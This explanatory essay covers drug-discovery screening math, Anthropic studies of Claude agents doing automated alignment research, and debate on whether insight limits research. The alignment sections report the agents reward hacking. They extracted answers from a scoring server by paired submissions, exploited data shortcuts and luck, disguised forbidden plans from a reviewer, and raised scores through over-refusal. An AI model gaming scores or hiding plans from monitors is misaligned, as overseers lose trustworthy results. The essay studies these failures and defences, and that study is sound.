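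Both values are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across candidates. They follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, with correlation ρ. This correlation is the test's predictive validity, which ranges from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one.

A candidate goes forward if its score reaches a threshold y\*, and it is a good candidate if its reference value reaches another threshold r\*. The quality of the decisions is then

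share of chosen candidates that are good = P(Y ≥ y\* and R ≥ r\*) / P(Y ≥ y\*)

Throughput has its effect through y\*. To pick only the top one in 1,000, a lab has to screen about 1,000 candidates for each one it picks, so a faster lab can be more selective.

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good, and a company screens 10,000 for each one it takes forward. Scannell and colleagues calculate that about 5% of the chosen candidates are good if the test has a correlation of 0.4, and about 10% if it has a correlation of 0.5. To reach 10% with the worse test, the company would have to screen about 40 times as many candidates, or 400,000 for each one chosen.

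The same improvement is worth even more screening when the tests are worse. On the same assumptions, the equations imply that raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 has the same effect as increasing throughput about 200 times, and raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 the same effect as increasing throughput about 15 times. Scannell and Bosley find that, in general, when good candidates are rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 can offset a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in throughput.

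Scannell and colleagues estimate that an improvement of 0.1 in correlation across all the work before Phase 1 could be worth tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars per candidate entering trials. Most people in drug discovery would hardly notice a difference of that size, though they would call a tenfold increase in throughput large. Even telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with any confidence takes a sample of hundreds.

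### The best of a thousand

A simpler calculation shows where the effect comes from. Suppose a lab tests N candidates and takes forward only the one with the highest score. In the model, a candidate's reference value is

R = ρY + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z is everything about the candidate that the test does not pick up. Z averages zero, even for the top scorer, so

expected true value of the top scorer = ρ × expected highest score

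The expected highest of N scores rises very slowly as N grows. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴ for it. The highest of 1,000 scores averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 averages 3.85.

With a correlation of 0.5, the best scorer among 1,000 candidates therefore has an expected true value of 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62. The table gives the results for other tests and numbers of candidates.

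| Correlation | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.63 | 2.92 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 3.47 | 3.95 | 4.38 |

Using a test with a correlation of 0.5, screening 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 raises the expected value from 1.62 to 1.93. Improving the correlation to 0.6 raises it to 1.94 with only 1,000 candidates. Each further tenfold increase in candidates adds a little less than the one before, while the expected value rises in proportion to the test's correlation. A perfect test of only 100 candidates would give 2.51, more than the 0.5 test gives with a million.

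These averages also explain why so many chosen candidates fail. If only one candidate in 1,000 is good enough, a successful candidate's true value must be at least 3.09 standard deviations above average. A lab that uses the 0.5 test and picks the top one in 10,000 gets candidates that average nearly 4 standard deviations above the mean on the test but only about 2 in true value. Most fall well short of 3.09, and the tenth that succeed do so largely because of qualities the test didn't measure.

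Scannell and colleagues use the model to show that Domagk's success need not be surprising. They compare a search of 200 compounds, using a test with a correlation of 0.8, to a search of ten million compounds, using a test with a correlation of 0.2. The expected true value of the top scorer is about 2.2 in the smaller search and about 1.1 in the larger one. Nobody has measured either correlation, so the comparison shows only that a large difference in test quality would be enough to explain the history.

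### What the model assumes

The result depends on good candidates being rare. Scannell and colleagues say that the model applies when fewer than about 10% of randomly chosen candidates would succeed, which covers early drug discovery but not later trials. If 30% of candidates are good, even a test with a correlation of 0.4 can pick mostly good ones. The model also assumes a very large supply of candidates, which is realistic for drugs because chemists could make far more compounds than anyone will ever test.

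Scannell and Bosley used the normal distribution for convenience. When they repeated their analysis with other distributions, the results were often similar and sometimes different. The choice of distribution could matter a lot in practice. In the normal model, more screening always helps at least slightly, as long as the correlation is above zero. But if some candidates score extremely high for irrelevant reasons, as compounds that fluoresce by themselves do in a fluorescence test, a larger search may mostly find more of those.

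The model also leaves out how hard it is to develop a better test. It shows that raising the correlation by 0.1 can be worth as much as raising throughput 40-fold, but a company can simply buy faster robots, whereas it may have no idea how to develop a better test for Alzheimer's drugs. Buying the robots may therefore be sensible, even though they add little.

Adding more tests of the same quality is not a very good substitute for a better one either. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of the candidates are good, and each test passes a tenth of all candidates. With a single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, researchers find one good candidate for every 14 they screen. With three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome and with one another, they have to screen 70 to find one, and a smaller share of the candidates that pass all three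 tests are good.

A second test can even make decisions worse if it agrees closely with the first and is only weakly related to the outcome. Matching the results of older laboratory tests therefore does not by itself make a new one valid. Scannell told Lubroth that he looks for "uncorrelated wrongness", meaning tests that are all imperfect but for different reasons, so that their errors tend to cancel out. He gave the example of a compound that had protected nerve cells in 12 blinded, placebo-controlled studies of very different injuries in macaques, rats, mice and pigs. He co-founded the company developing drugs from this work, so he has a stake in the example.

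### Why bad tests stay in use

The model shows that a small fall in predictive validity could cancel out a huge gain in speed, but not that validity actually fell. Scannell and Bosley suggest that it might have fallen because researchers stop needing good tests once those tests have led to effective drugs. Animal models of stomach acid, for instance, led to drugs so effective that nobody now needs many more of them. Poor tests don't lead to cures, so the diseases remain a problem and researchers keep using the tests because they have nothing better. Over time, the tests still in use would get worse on average, even if no single test changed.

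They present this as a hypothesis, and it is very hard to check. Companies test only a tiny fraction of candidates in people, nearly always those that scored well, so nobody learns how the rest would have done. The indirect evidence fits the hypothesis, though. Scannell and colleagues cite an analysis of about 15,000 pairings of a drug mechanism with a disease, which found very high success rates for drugs that block stomach acid and very low ones for cancer drugs. Cancer researchers have for decades relied on fast-growing cell lines, which resemble only a minority of tumours.

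Stroke research shows that a test can mislead even when the biology seems simple. An ischaemic stroke happens when a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain, and researchers can block an artery in a rat. By 2007, at least 883 candidate drugs had been tried in animals with some evidence of benefit, and 97 of these had gone into human trials. Only aspirin and a drug that dissolves clots clearly worked.

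Timing was one of the problems. In 19 animal studies of a stroke drug called tirilazad, the animals typically received it ten minutes after the stroke began, while patients in the failed human trials typically received it after five hours. Many animal studies also measured the size of the damaged area, while the main human trials measured how well patients recovered. Running the animal experiments faster would not have fixed either problem.

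Early drug researchers often avoided the difficulty by moving quickly to tests on people. Raminderpal Singh and Scannell point out in Drug Target Review (October 2025) that every major class of antidepressant came from giving compounds to people and watching what happened. Scannell says that "people are a pretty good model of people." Much of that work would be unethical today, and protecting patients accounts for some of the lost productivity.

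Companies also have weak incentives to build better tests. The OECD essay explains that a company can patent a new compound, but once early trials show that a new mechanism works, competitors can pursue the same mechanism without paying for the test that found it. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials because of results from laboratory models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. Managers also find it much easier to count compounds screened per week than to estimate how well a test's results correlate with an outcome ten years away. According to Scannell, scientists rarely tell their managers that their models are rubbish, because they fear losing their programmes.

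### Better tests and more of them

Higher throughput still helps, and it helps most when a lab already has a good test. In the table, going from 1,000 candidates to a million adds 0.32 to the expected value when the correlation is 0.2, and 1.46 when it is 0.9. Scannell told Lubroth in 2026 that quality beats quantity, but that "the best thing is quality plus quantity".

The clearest case is hepatitis C, a viral infection of the liver. Researchers isolated the virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells, so they had no good way to test drugs against it. About a decade later, a group created "replicons", shortened versions of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves reliably inside cultured cells. A replicon lacks the genes for the virus's outer structure, so it is in one sense less realistic than the whole virus. But it keeps the machinery that many of the new drugs would target,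 and it gives a signal researchers can measure.

Companies then built high-throughput screens around replicons. These screens and related tests were critical to discovering most of the first classes of drugs that act directly on the virus, and to developing all of them. The new drugs cure most patients quickly, and they replaced a treatment that often failed and that patients tolerated badly. The robots were similar to those that had found no antibiotics, but they were testing compounds on something that behaved enough like the disease.

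Genetics has improved predictive validity in other areas. Drug projects with human genetic evidence for their target are roughly twice as likely to succeed as those without it, according to Scannell and colleagues. This evidence is strongest for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, and it may explain part of the rise in approvals since 2010. It has been much less useful for common diseases in which many genes each play a small part.

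A company can also check a test before relying on it by using it on drugs whose effects in people are already known and seeing whether the results match. This is practical only where many drugs have already reached human trials. For a disease with no effective treatment, researchers have little to compare the test with, so they have to judge it by how closely it resembles the disease and how closely its measurements match those of a later trial.

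Some AI companies begin with human data or a carefully chosen biological test and use AI to get more out of it, which Scannell finds promising. Others pick the test that is easiest to automate. Feeding AI with data from poor biological models, he said, "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He thinks drug research is a series of decisions about which candidates to believe in, and that people go wrong by treating it as manufacturing, where making and testing more items faster brings more products.

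### An AI-found drug still needs a trial

Rentosertib will show how some of this works in practice. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), used AI to identify the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. In a Phase 2 trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start.

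Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said the company's record times for going from nothing to a candidate ready for development are 9 to 18 months. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," he added (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

The Phase 3 trial, which Insilico launched in July 2026, is an ordinary one. Its 320 patients, at about 50 sites, take either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks without knowing which. The company expects to enrol the last patient by November 2028, have first results by December 2029, and win approval by September 2030 if all goes well.

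Insilico chose TNIK at the end of 2019, so the whole project would take nearly 11 years if approval came in late 2030. Suppose the early stage took 18 months, the slow end of the company's range. If a better AI had done that work instantly, approval would come in early 2029 instead, and the whole project would be about 16% faster.

Finding and enrolling patients took about 28 of the 41 months between the trial's launch and its first results. More sites could have shortened this, if they had found enough patients with a fairly rare disease. But even if all 320 patients had started on the same day, the company would still have had to wait a year to measure the drug's effect on their lungs over that time.

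A shorter trial would give an answer sooner, but the answer might be worse. The Phase 2 result already shows improvement after 12 weeks, and the purpose of Phase 3 is to find out whether that improvement predicts what happens to patients over a longer time.

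## What happened when AI agents did alignment research themselves?

Insilico Medicine has to follow its patients for a year to learn whether its drug helps their lungs. An experiment on a small language model can produce a score within two hours, so AI agents working on alignment can repeat the research loop many times in a week. Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme tried this in 2026 with agents running on Claude, the company's AI model. The agents chose the ideas, wrote the code, ran the training and read the scores, while people set the problems and designed the tests.

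### Nine agents and one score

In the weak-to-strong problem, a strong model has to learn from the partly wrong labels of a weaker one. Wen and colleagues measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

All three values are accuracies, and the ceiling is the accuracy the strong model would reach with correct labels. A program can calculate the score without human judgement, which makes the problem outcome-gradable. Most alignment problems are messier, and the team deliberately chose one that suited automation.

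Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on a task in which the strong model decides which of two chat replies is better. Their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the same task, each in an isolated workspace. They could post findings on a shared forum and copy one another's code. The workspaces did not contain the correct labels, so the agents sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned a score.

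The agents' best method reached 0.97 within five days. By then they had worked a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

Some of their methods were simple. One trains the strong model on the half of the examples that the weak model is most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. It scored 0.68, nearly three times the human result. A more elaborate method, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely each of the weak model's labels is to be right, based on the weak model's confidence and whether the strong model agrees when prompted with the same question in several ways before any training. The method then trains the strong model on the corrected labels and repeats the estimate using the improved model's answers.

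The comparison with the two researchers somewhat favors the agents. The researchers were tuning other people's methods, while the agents could invent their own. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. That probably can't explain a gap as wide as 0.23 to 0.97, but it makes results on other data more informative than the headline score.

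### Did the methods work elsewhere?

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how two of the best methods scored on new tasks, in which the strong model judges whether a solution to a maths or coding problem is correct. The researchers could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on maths, and its score of 0.47 on code was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code than for maths.

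The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's training system. The method estimates whether each label is right, and Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective, although Wen and colleagues list it at 0.78. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The method works only if the untrained model can already tell, to some extent, which reply is better, and on the production data that signal was too weak to correct many labels. The team had only asked the model to pick A or B immediately, and suspects that letting it reason first might have helped. One unsuccessful attempt with one method is weak evidence about whether agents' ideas transfer in general. But the small-model scores alone would have suggested an improvement of much more than half a point.

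### Ideas in bulk

The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or changing how much weight each training example gets. They also ran nine agents without these directions. Those agents soon settled on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They improved more slowly and ended with a lower score, though it was still almost triple the human score.

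During development, the team tried having Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before any experiments began, which worked much worse. The pool again leaned heavily towards self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly fixed that. Many ideas that sounded principled also failed, and agents that had committed to them wasted compute they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results.

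This evidence comes from development runs, which the team did not repeat at full scale. If it holds up, it complicates the question of whether ideas or experiments are the limit, because Claude had better ideas while experimenting than it had beforehand. Quick results seem to have improved its ideas, much as Gerbrand Ceder said they did for the people in his materials lab.

Anthropic suggests that having many ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste", a good researcher's sense of what will work. Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail, so on this problem, researchers relying on their own taste would have ruled out some good methods.

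### Four kinds of cheating

The agents also reward-hacked, meaning they raised a score without achieving what it was meant to measure. Wen and colleagues describe four kinds of reward hacking and say they hadn't predicted any of them.

The agents found shortcuts in the data. On the maths problems, the most common answer was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the weak model. On the coding problems, agents worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to write correct code.

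Agents also exploited luck. Training involves random choices, so the same method gives slightly different results each time. The agents trained many versions, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation.

On the coding problems, some agents wrote tests and ran the solutions against them. This is a sensible way to check code, but it defeats the purpose of an experiment about learning from a weak supervisor.

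The most inventive trick was to extract correct answers from the scoring server. An agent submitted its predictions twice, changing only one prediction, and the submission with the higher score had the right answer for that example. Agents used the trick on the five examples they were least sure about.

The team detected and disqualified these entries, but after it patched the environment, the agents found new hacks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten across hundreds of hours of work. Some of the shortcuts also worked on test data from a different source, so the usual check for overfitting would have missed them. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

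### Ten alignment failures

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues covered ten problems instead of one, with five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on each. Four other agents first surveyed the literature. Before an agent could start its half-hour training run, it had to write a short paper describing its method, and a monitor had to check that its code did not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

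For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The overall result is the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, its overall result is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 40%. If it closes none of the gap on just one benchmark, its overall result is zero.

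The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each of the ten failures. Their best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking by the target model. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though the largest of these had only 14 billion parameters.

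A harder test used Petri, an open-source tool for audits in which one AI model tries to get another to misbehave. The selected methods made the models safer on almost every kind of failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. Since nobody had used Petri to choose the methods, this is probably the best evidence that the agents had changed how the models behave in general.

The summary of the results understates the side effects. The study disqualified methods that clearly damaged general abilities, but all ten winning methods made their models worse at following instructions. In five cases, the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. These methods passed because the check used fairly small samples and could only catch drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

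When Chen and colleagues first published the study, its title said that automated researchers could "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. A later version dropped that word and limited the claim to well-characterised failures.

### Were the agents better than people?

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas. The team implemented each one as described and trained the model with it three times. The researchers had no chance to see a score and try again.

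| Failure | Human ideas | Best human idea closed | Agents' best method closed | Hours until agents passed the best human idea | Methods agents tried in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 68% | 82% | 9.7 | 163 |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% | 14.5 | 152 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% | 7.4 | 221 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 15% at most | 79% | 2.8 | 151 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23%, but damaged other abilities | 41% | 3.5 | 162 |
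| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% | 6.7 | 170 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% | 0.0 | 44 |

(Prompt injection means following instructions that somebody has hidden in material the model is processing.)

The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic gives the example of deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs and the six human ideas closed 20% on average. Comparing these averages makes the difference between the best methods look bigger than it was, because one human idea closed 68% and the other five must have averaged only about 10%.

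The study reports that the agents took the lead after 6.4 hours, but not how many methods they had tried by then, so the number has to be estimated. In the runs in the table, excluding the reward hacking run, agents tried between 151 and 221 methods per run in at most 48 hours, or at least three to five an hour. At that pace, a team would have tried 20 to 30 methods in 6.4 hours. The pace was faster if a run stopped early because its score had levelled off. However, five agents that each train for half an hour per method can test at most ten methods an hour, or 64 in 6.4 hours.

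The agents typically needed 20 to 60 attempts to beat the best of a handful of human ideas, each tried once. On six of the seven failures, the agents' first attempts were no better than the best human idea.

On social bias, all four human ideas scored zero, but for the first 6.7 hours the agents' methods also scored zero or failed the check on general abilities. By the same estimate, that means at least 20 unsuccessful methods. Scoring above zero on a first attempt is very hard because the score is a geometric mean, so an idea that greatly improves two benchmarks and does nothing for the third gets no credit. An agent could see which benchmark was lowering its score and fix the problem in its next attempt, but a human researcher could not.

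Chen and colleagues publish only one pair of ideas in full, the best human idea for deception and the agents' best method, and the two are similar. Both start from facts that the model states correctly when nobody is pressuring it, and train it to give the same answer under pressure. The human researcher concentrated the training on prompts where the model had given in to pressure. The agents' method used pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, so that the model would learn to correct only the false ones. The researcher described the training settings as starting values to tune, but nobody tuned them.

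The study also included 30 runs in which the agents began with a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. The result also suggests that the human ideas were good starting points, although the agents could abandon them. The agents' later work seems to have mattered more than who supplied the first idea.

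Most of the agents' lead therefore seems to come from testing. Some of it may also be luck, since the highest of about 150 noisy scores tends to be too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The missing experiment would let people see their scores and revise their methods for 48 hours. The weak-to-strong study comes closer to this. Its two researchers spent a week improving their results and still lost by a wide margin, but they were working with existing methods.

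Where the lead comes from may not matter to a developer deciding how to spend money. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, plus the chips for training, and a researcher who spent all eight hours on one idea cost $1,200. If good methods come from trying many things, agents can try them for much less than researchers can.

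### More attempts at the same tests

Extra attempts brought steeply diminishing returns. Across the ten failures, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run.

Higher benchmark scores also did not always mean safer behaviour. For two failures, the team took methods from different places in the ranking and audited each 100 times with Petri, which scores behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10.

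| | Untrained model | Near the bottom | A tenth of the way up | About halfway up | At or near the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking achieved nearly all of the improvement that the top methods did. On deception, the winning method did no better in the audit than the average one, so improving on the average method had mostly raised benchmark scores. There may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or the small models may have been about as safe as they could get. Chen and colleagues add that the gains might be shrinking rather than stopping, and that eight methods are too few to tell.

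Agents that optimised a single benchmark did much worse. One team closed 70.9% of the gap on a prompt injection benchmark, but its method closed only 2.0% on one related benchmark and made results worse on another (−11.9%). The researchers then set up three larger teams to work on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. Together they trained 453 methods. Each team's winning method improved results on its own benchmark but, on average, barely improved them on the others.

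The kind of method mattered more than the number of attempts in another experiment, on sycophancy. Here the researchers restricted what the agents could do:

| What the agents could use | Best share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on existing public examples | 6.0% |
| Ordinary training on any examples they could construct | 4.5% |
| The same, plus matching a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
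| Any method | 26.4% |

The added technique pulls a model's whole probability distribution towards that of an unchanged copy of itself, whereas ordinary training teaches the model to reproduce example answers. One way to use it is to show the copy a question without any pressure from the user, and train the model to respond the same way when the user applies pressure. The agents that could construct any examples they liked tried the most methods but came last. Every group proposed at least 150 methods, so a shortage of attempts cannot explain the difference. Each row of the table comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the jump from 4.5% to 18.7% is large.

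This is some of the best evidence in either study that ideas still matter. The researchers named the technique in the instructions for the 18.7% run, but when the agents had no restrictions, they chose a version of it without being told to and built their best method on it.

Chen and colleagues also gave agents much more compute. For a week, 12 agents with eight H100 chips each worked on an open model with 32 billion parameters, and another 12 worked on one with 72 billion. That is about 16,000 chip-hours per model, compared with roughly 80 hours of training in a typical run on a small model. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, as measured by a combined Petri score out of 100.

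The best acceptable result was 21.6 for the smaller model and 38.7 for the larger one. The agents found the larger model's best result 80 hours before the end, and 112 further submissions did not improve on it. They could reach higher scores by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. One version of the smaller model scored 48.0 this way, but the researchers had expected this and set up a check to reject it. Without the check, the agents would have delivered a less useful model and reported more than twice the progress.

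### Work on a stronger model

In the experiments so far, a strong model repaired weaker ones. A developer that automates alignment will eventually need a model to help align its stronger successor. As an early test, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to work on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The unfinished model had received some training on alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

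The agent could create training data but could not change the training method, a restriction meant to keep the experiment fast. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

Anthropic says this made the agent's solution about 15,000 times as efficient as the company's production procedure. The comparison favours the agent, because production training has to deal with far more than ten failures. The agent was also optimising its score on the Petri audit itself, whereas in the main experiments Petri was an independent check on methods that agents had developed using other tests.

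Even so, this is a more encouraging result than the half-point improvement on Sonnet 4 a few months earlier. This time the agent worked directly on the large model, so its methods didn't have to transfer from a small one. It also succeeded using only new training data, an approach that had barely worked for sycophancy in a model with two billion parameters. The experiments are too different for a strict comparison, but they suggest that the methods that matter most for a small model may not matter most for a large one.

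### Less cheating, as far as anyone can tell

After each run on the ten failures, a monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent used training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a method that the study reported.

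The study's design probably helped. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they could not extract answers by changing one prediction at a time. The operating system also blocked their access to the hidden benchmark. The researchers had learned from the first study what to guard against.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning. But Anthropic warns that future models might not. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder could tamper with the scoring or report only its most favourable runs.

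### Who designs the tests?

Both studies support Wen and colleagues' view that the main bottleneck is moving to the design of evaluations, at least for problems like the ones they chose. The agents had plenty of ideas and could test them quickly, but the results depended heavily on whether the tests were broad enough and ruled out easy ways to cheat. People did much of the work of ensuring this. In the ten-failures study, human researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark.

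Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. The agents need a benchmark to improve against, but some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have written one. Neither study tested fuzzy tasks, where success is a matter of judgement.

Cycle time could also become a problem again. Half an hour of training and a quick benchmark are enough to study a model that gives in to a user's mistake. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on something for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to progress more slowly in that case, and perhaps to fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. Among other things, they propose training a model to predict whether a method will work, so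 that only the most promising methods go into the long experiments. Its predictions would stand in for some of those experiments, so researchers would have to find out how often they were right.

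## Is the missing ingredient insight?

The agents in Anthropic's studies beat the researchers' ideas largely by trying many methods against a score, on failures that people had already identified and found a way to measure. The best argument that thinking limits alignment research is about that earlier work of identifying and measuring failures. On this view, the field lacks the concepts it needs to define what it is looking for, and more experiments won't help much until someone develops those concepts.

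### Do alignment researchers stack?

Some people who have worked on alignment for a long time say that its researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. Each newcomer with a strong vision seems to start a new direction, which barely helps people working on other directions. Good assistants might make a researcher leading one of these directions twice as fast, but not ten times as fast. The proposed explanation is that there are a huge number of possible approaches, most people can make progress only where they have an intuition to follow, and their intuitions rarely lead them to the same approach.

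The argument includes a deliberately crude model in which every research direction would eventually work, but only after 30 years of study. Adding a hundred researchers, each working on a new direction, would not shorten the 30-year wait.

Critics object to the fixed 30 years. If the time is partly random, somebody will probably get lucky when many people try. Suppose each direction needs at least *m* years and takes 30 on average, and that success is equally likely at any moment after the minimum. With *n* independent directions,

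expected years until the first success = m + (30 − m)/n

| Independent directions | Always 30 years | At least 10 years, 30 on average | No minimum, 30 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| 100 | 30 | 10.2 | 0.3 |

With no minimum, a hundred separate directions are as good as a hundred people who stack perfectly. With a ten-year minimum, going from 10 directions to 100 saves less than two years. (If most directions lead nowhere, which seems more realistic, having more of them also raises the chance that any succeeds.)

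AI could change both numbers. More agents could pursue more research directions, though copies of one model may share the same intuitions, as Claude's drift towards self-training suggests. How much AI could shorten the ten-year minimum depends on what takes up the time. An agent that thinks 30 times as fast as a person would get through ten years of thinking in four months, but it would save little time if those years were spent waiting for experiments to finish or for someone to build more capable models to study.

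Another reply is that fields mature as evidence builds up. The first people to work on alignment had to guess which approaches deserved attention. Newcomers today can read about what they tried and why it failed, so even failed work saves them time. Critics also point to nuclear engineering, where it took years, thousands of people and data from real meltdowns to make reactors mostly safe. They doubt that even a genius could have predicted the particular ways language models go wrong.

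If they are right, concepts still matter but come partly from experiments. The weak-to-strong study offers some support for this, since Claude had better ideas while experimenting than beforehand, though only on a small problem with a clear score. The comparison with engineering is weaker for a model that conceals its aims, because its developers would have no obvious failure to learn from, as engineers do when a reactor melts down.

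### How much would better researchers help?

Andrew Beam, the chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, similarly argues that in science generally, intelligence rather than throughput limits the greatest discoveries. He told Scientific American that most biology Nobels went to people who connected previously separate areas, and that brute force will only produce a slightly better drug.

If so, a model that has read most of the literature should be well placed to make such connections. But Lila builds AI for scientific reasoning, so Beam has a commercial interest in the claim. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is also at least a partial counterexample. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Brad Ringeisen, who runs the Innovative Genomics Institute, says in the same article that AlphaFold worked because it had a large, highly curated dataset.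 The system needed clever people as well as protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how fast research at their company would go if everyone were as good as the best employee, compared with everyone being as good as the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast. Better choice of experiments, which includes having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results, accounted for a factor of 3.25.

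Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed 4 before they saw the survey answers. Since a real company already employs some of its best people, they estimate that raising everyone else to that level would make it about 2.5 times as fast. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites the survey as a reason to distrust forecasts based on ordinary economic data, which show the effect of hiring more workers but not of having smarter ones.

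Eight friends' guesses about an imaginary company are weak evidence. The best researchers may also look better than they are because they get the best projects and the most compute. The question the friends answered was about making AI more capable, where researchers soon find out whether an idea worked. Taste might matter more in alignment, where feedback is poorer, but it would also be harder to recognize.

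The survey also covered a company of excellent people, who would differ from one another, whereas copies of one excellent model would share its blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that this could reduce the speed by anywhere from 5% to about 70%.

### What happened in mathematics

Mathematicians can do much of their work without experiments. They can also write a proof in a formal language and have a proof assistant, such as Lean, verify every step. Mathematics is therefore a good place to find out what a lot of thinking can achieve by itself.

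The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly could reach unlimited speeds within a finite time. The question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents settled the problem. On September 1, 2026, the company set an internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. It gave separate groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes question, so some tried to prove that flows stay smooth while others tried to show that they can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity (internal friction). OpenAI's staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents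 to it from the other Millennium problems and showed them the new solution. They also used another AI tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the rest.

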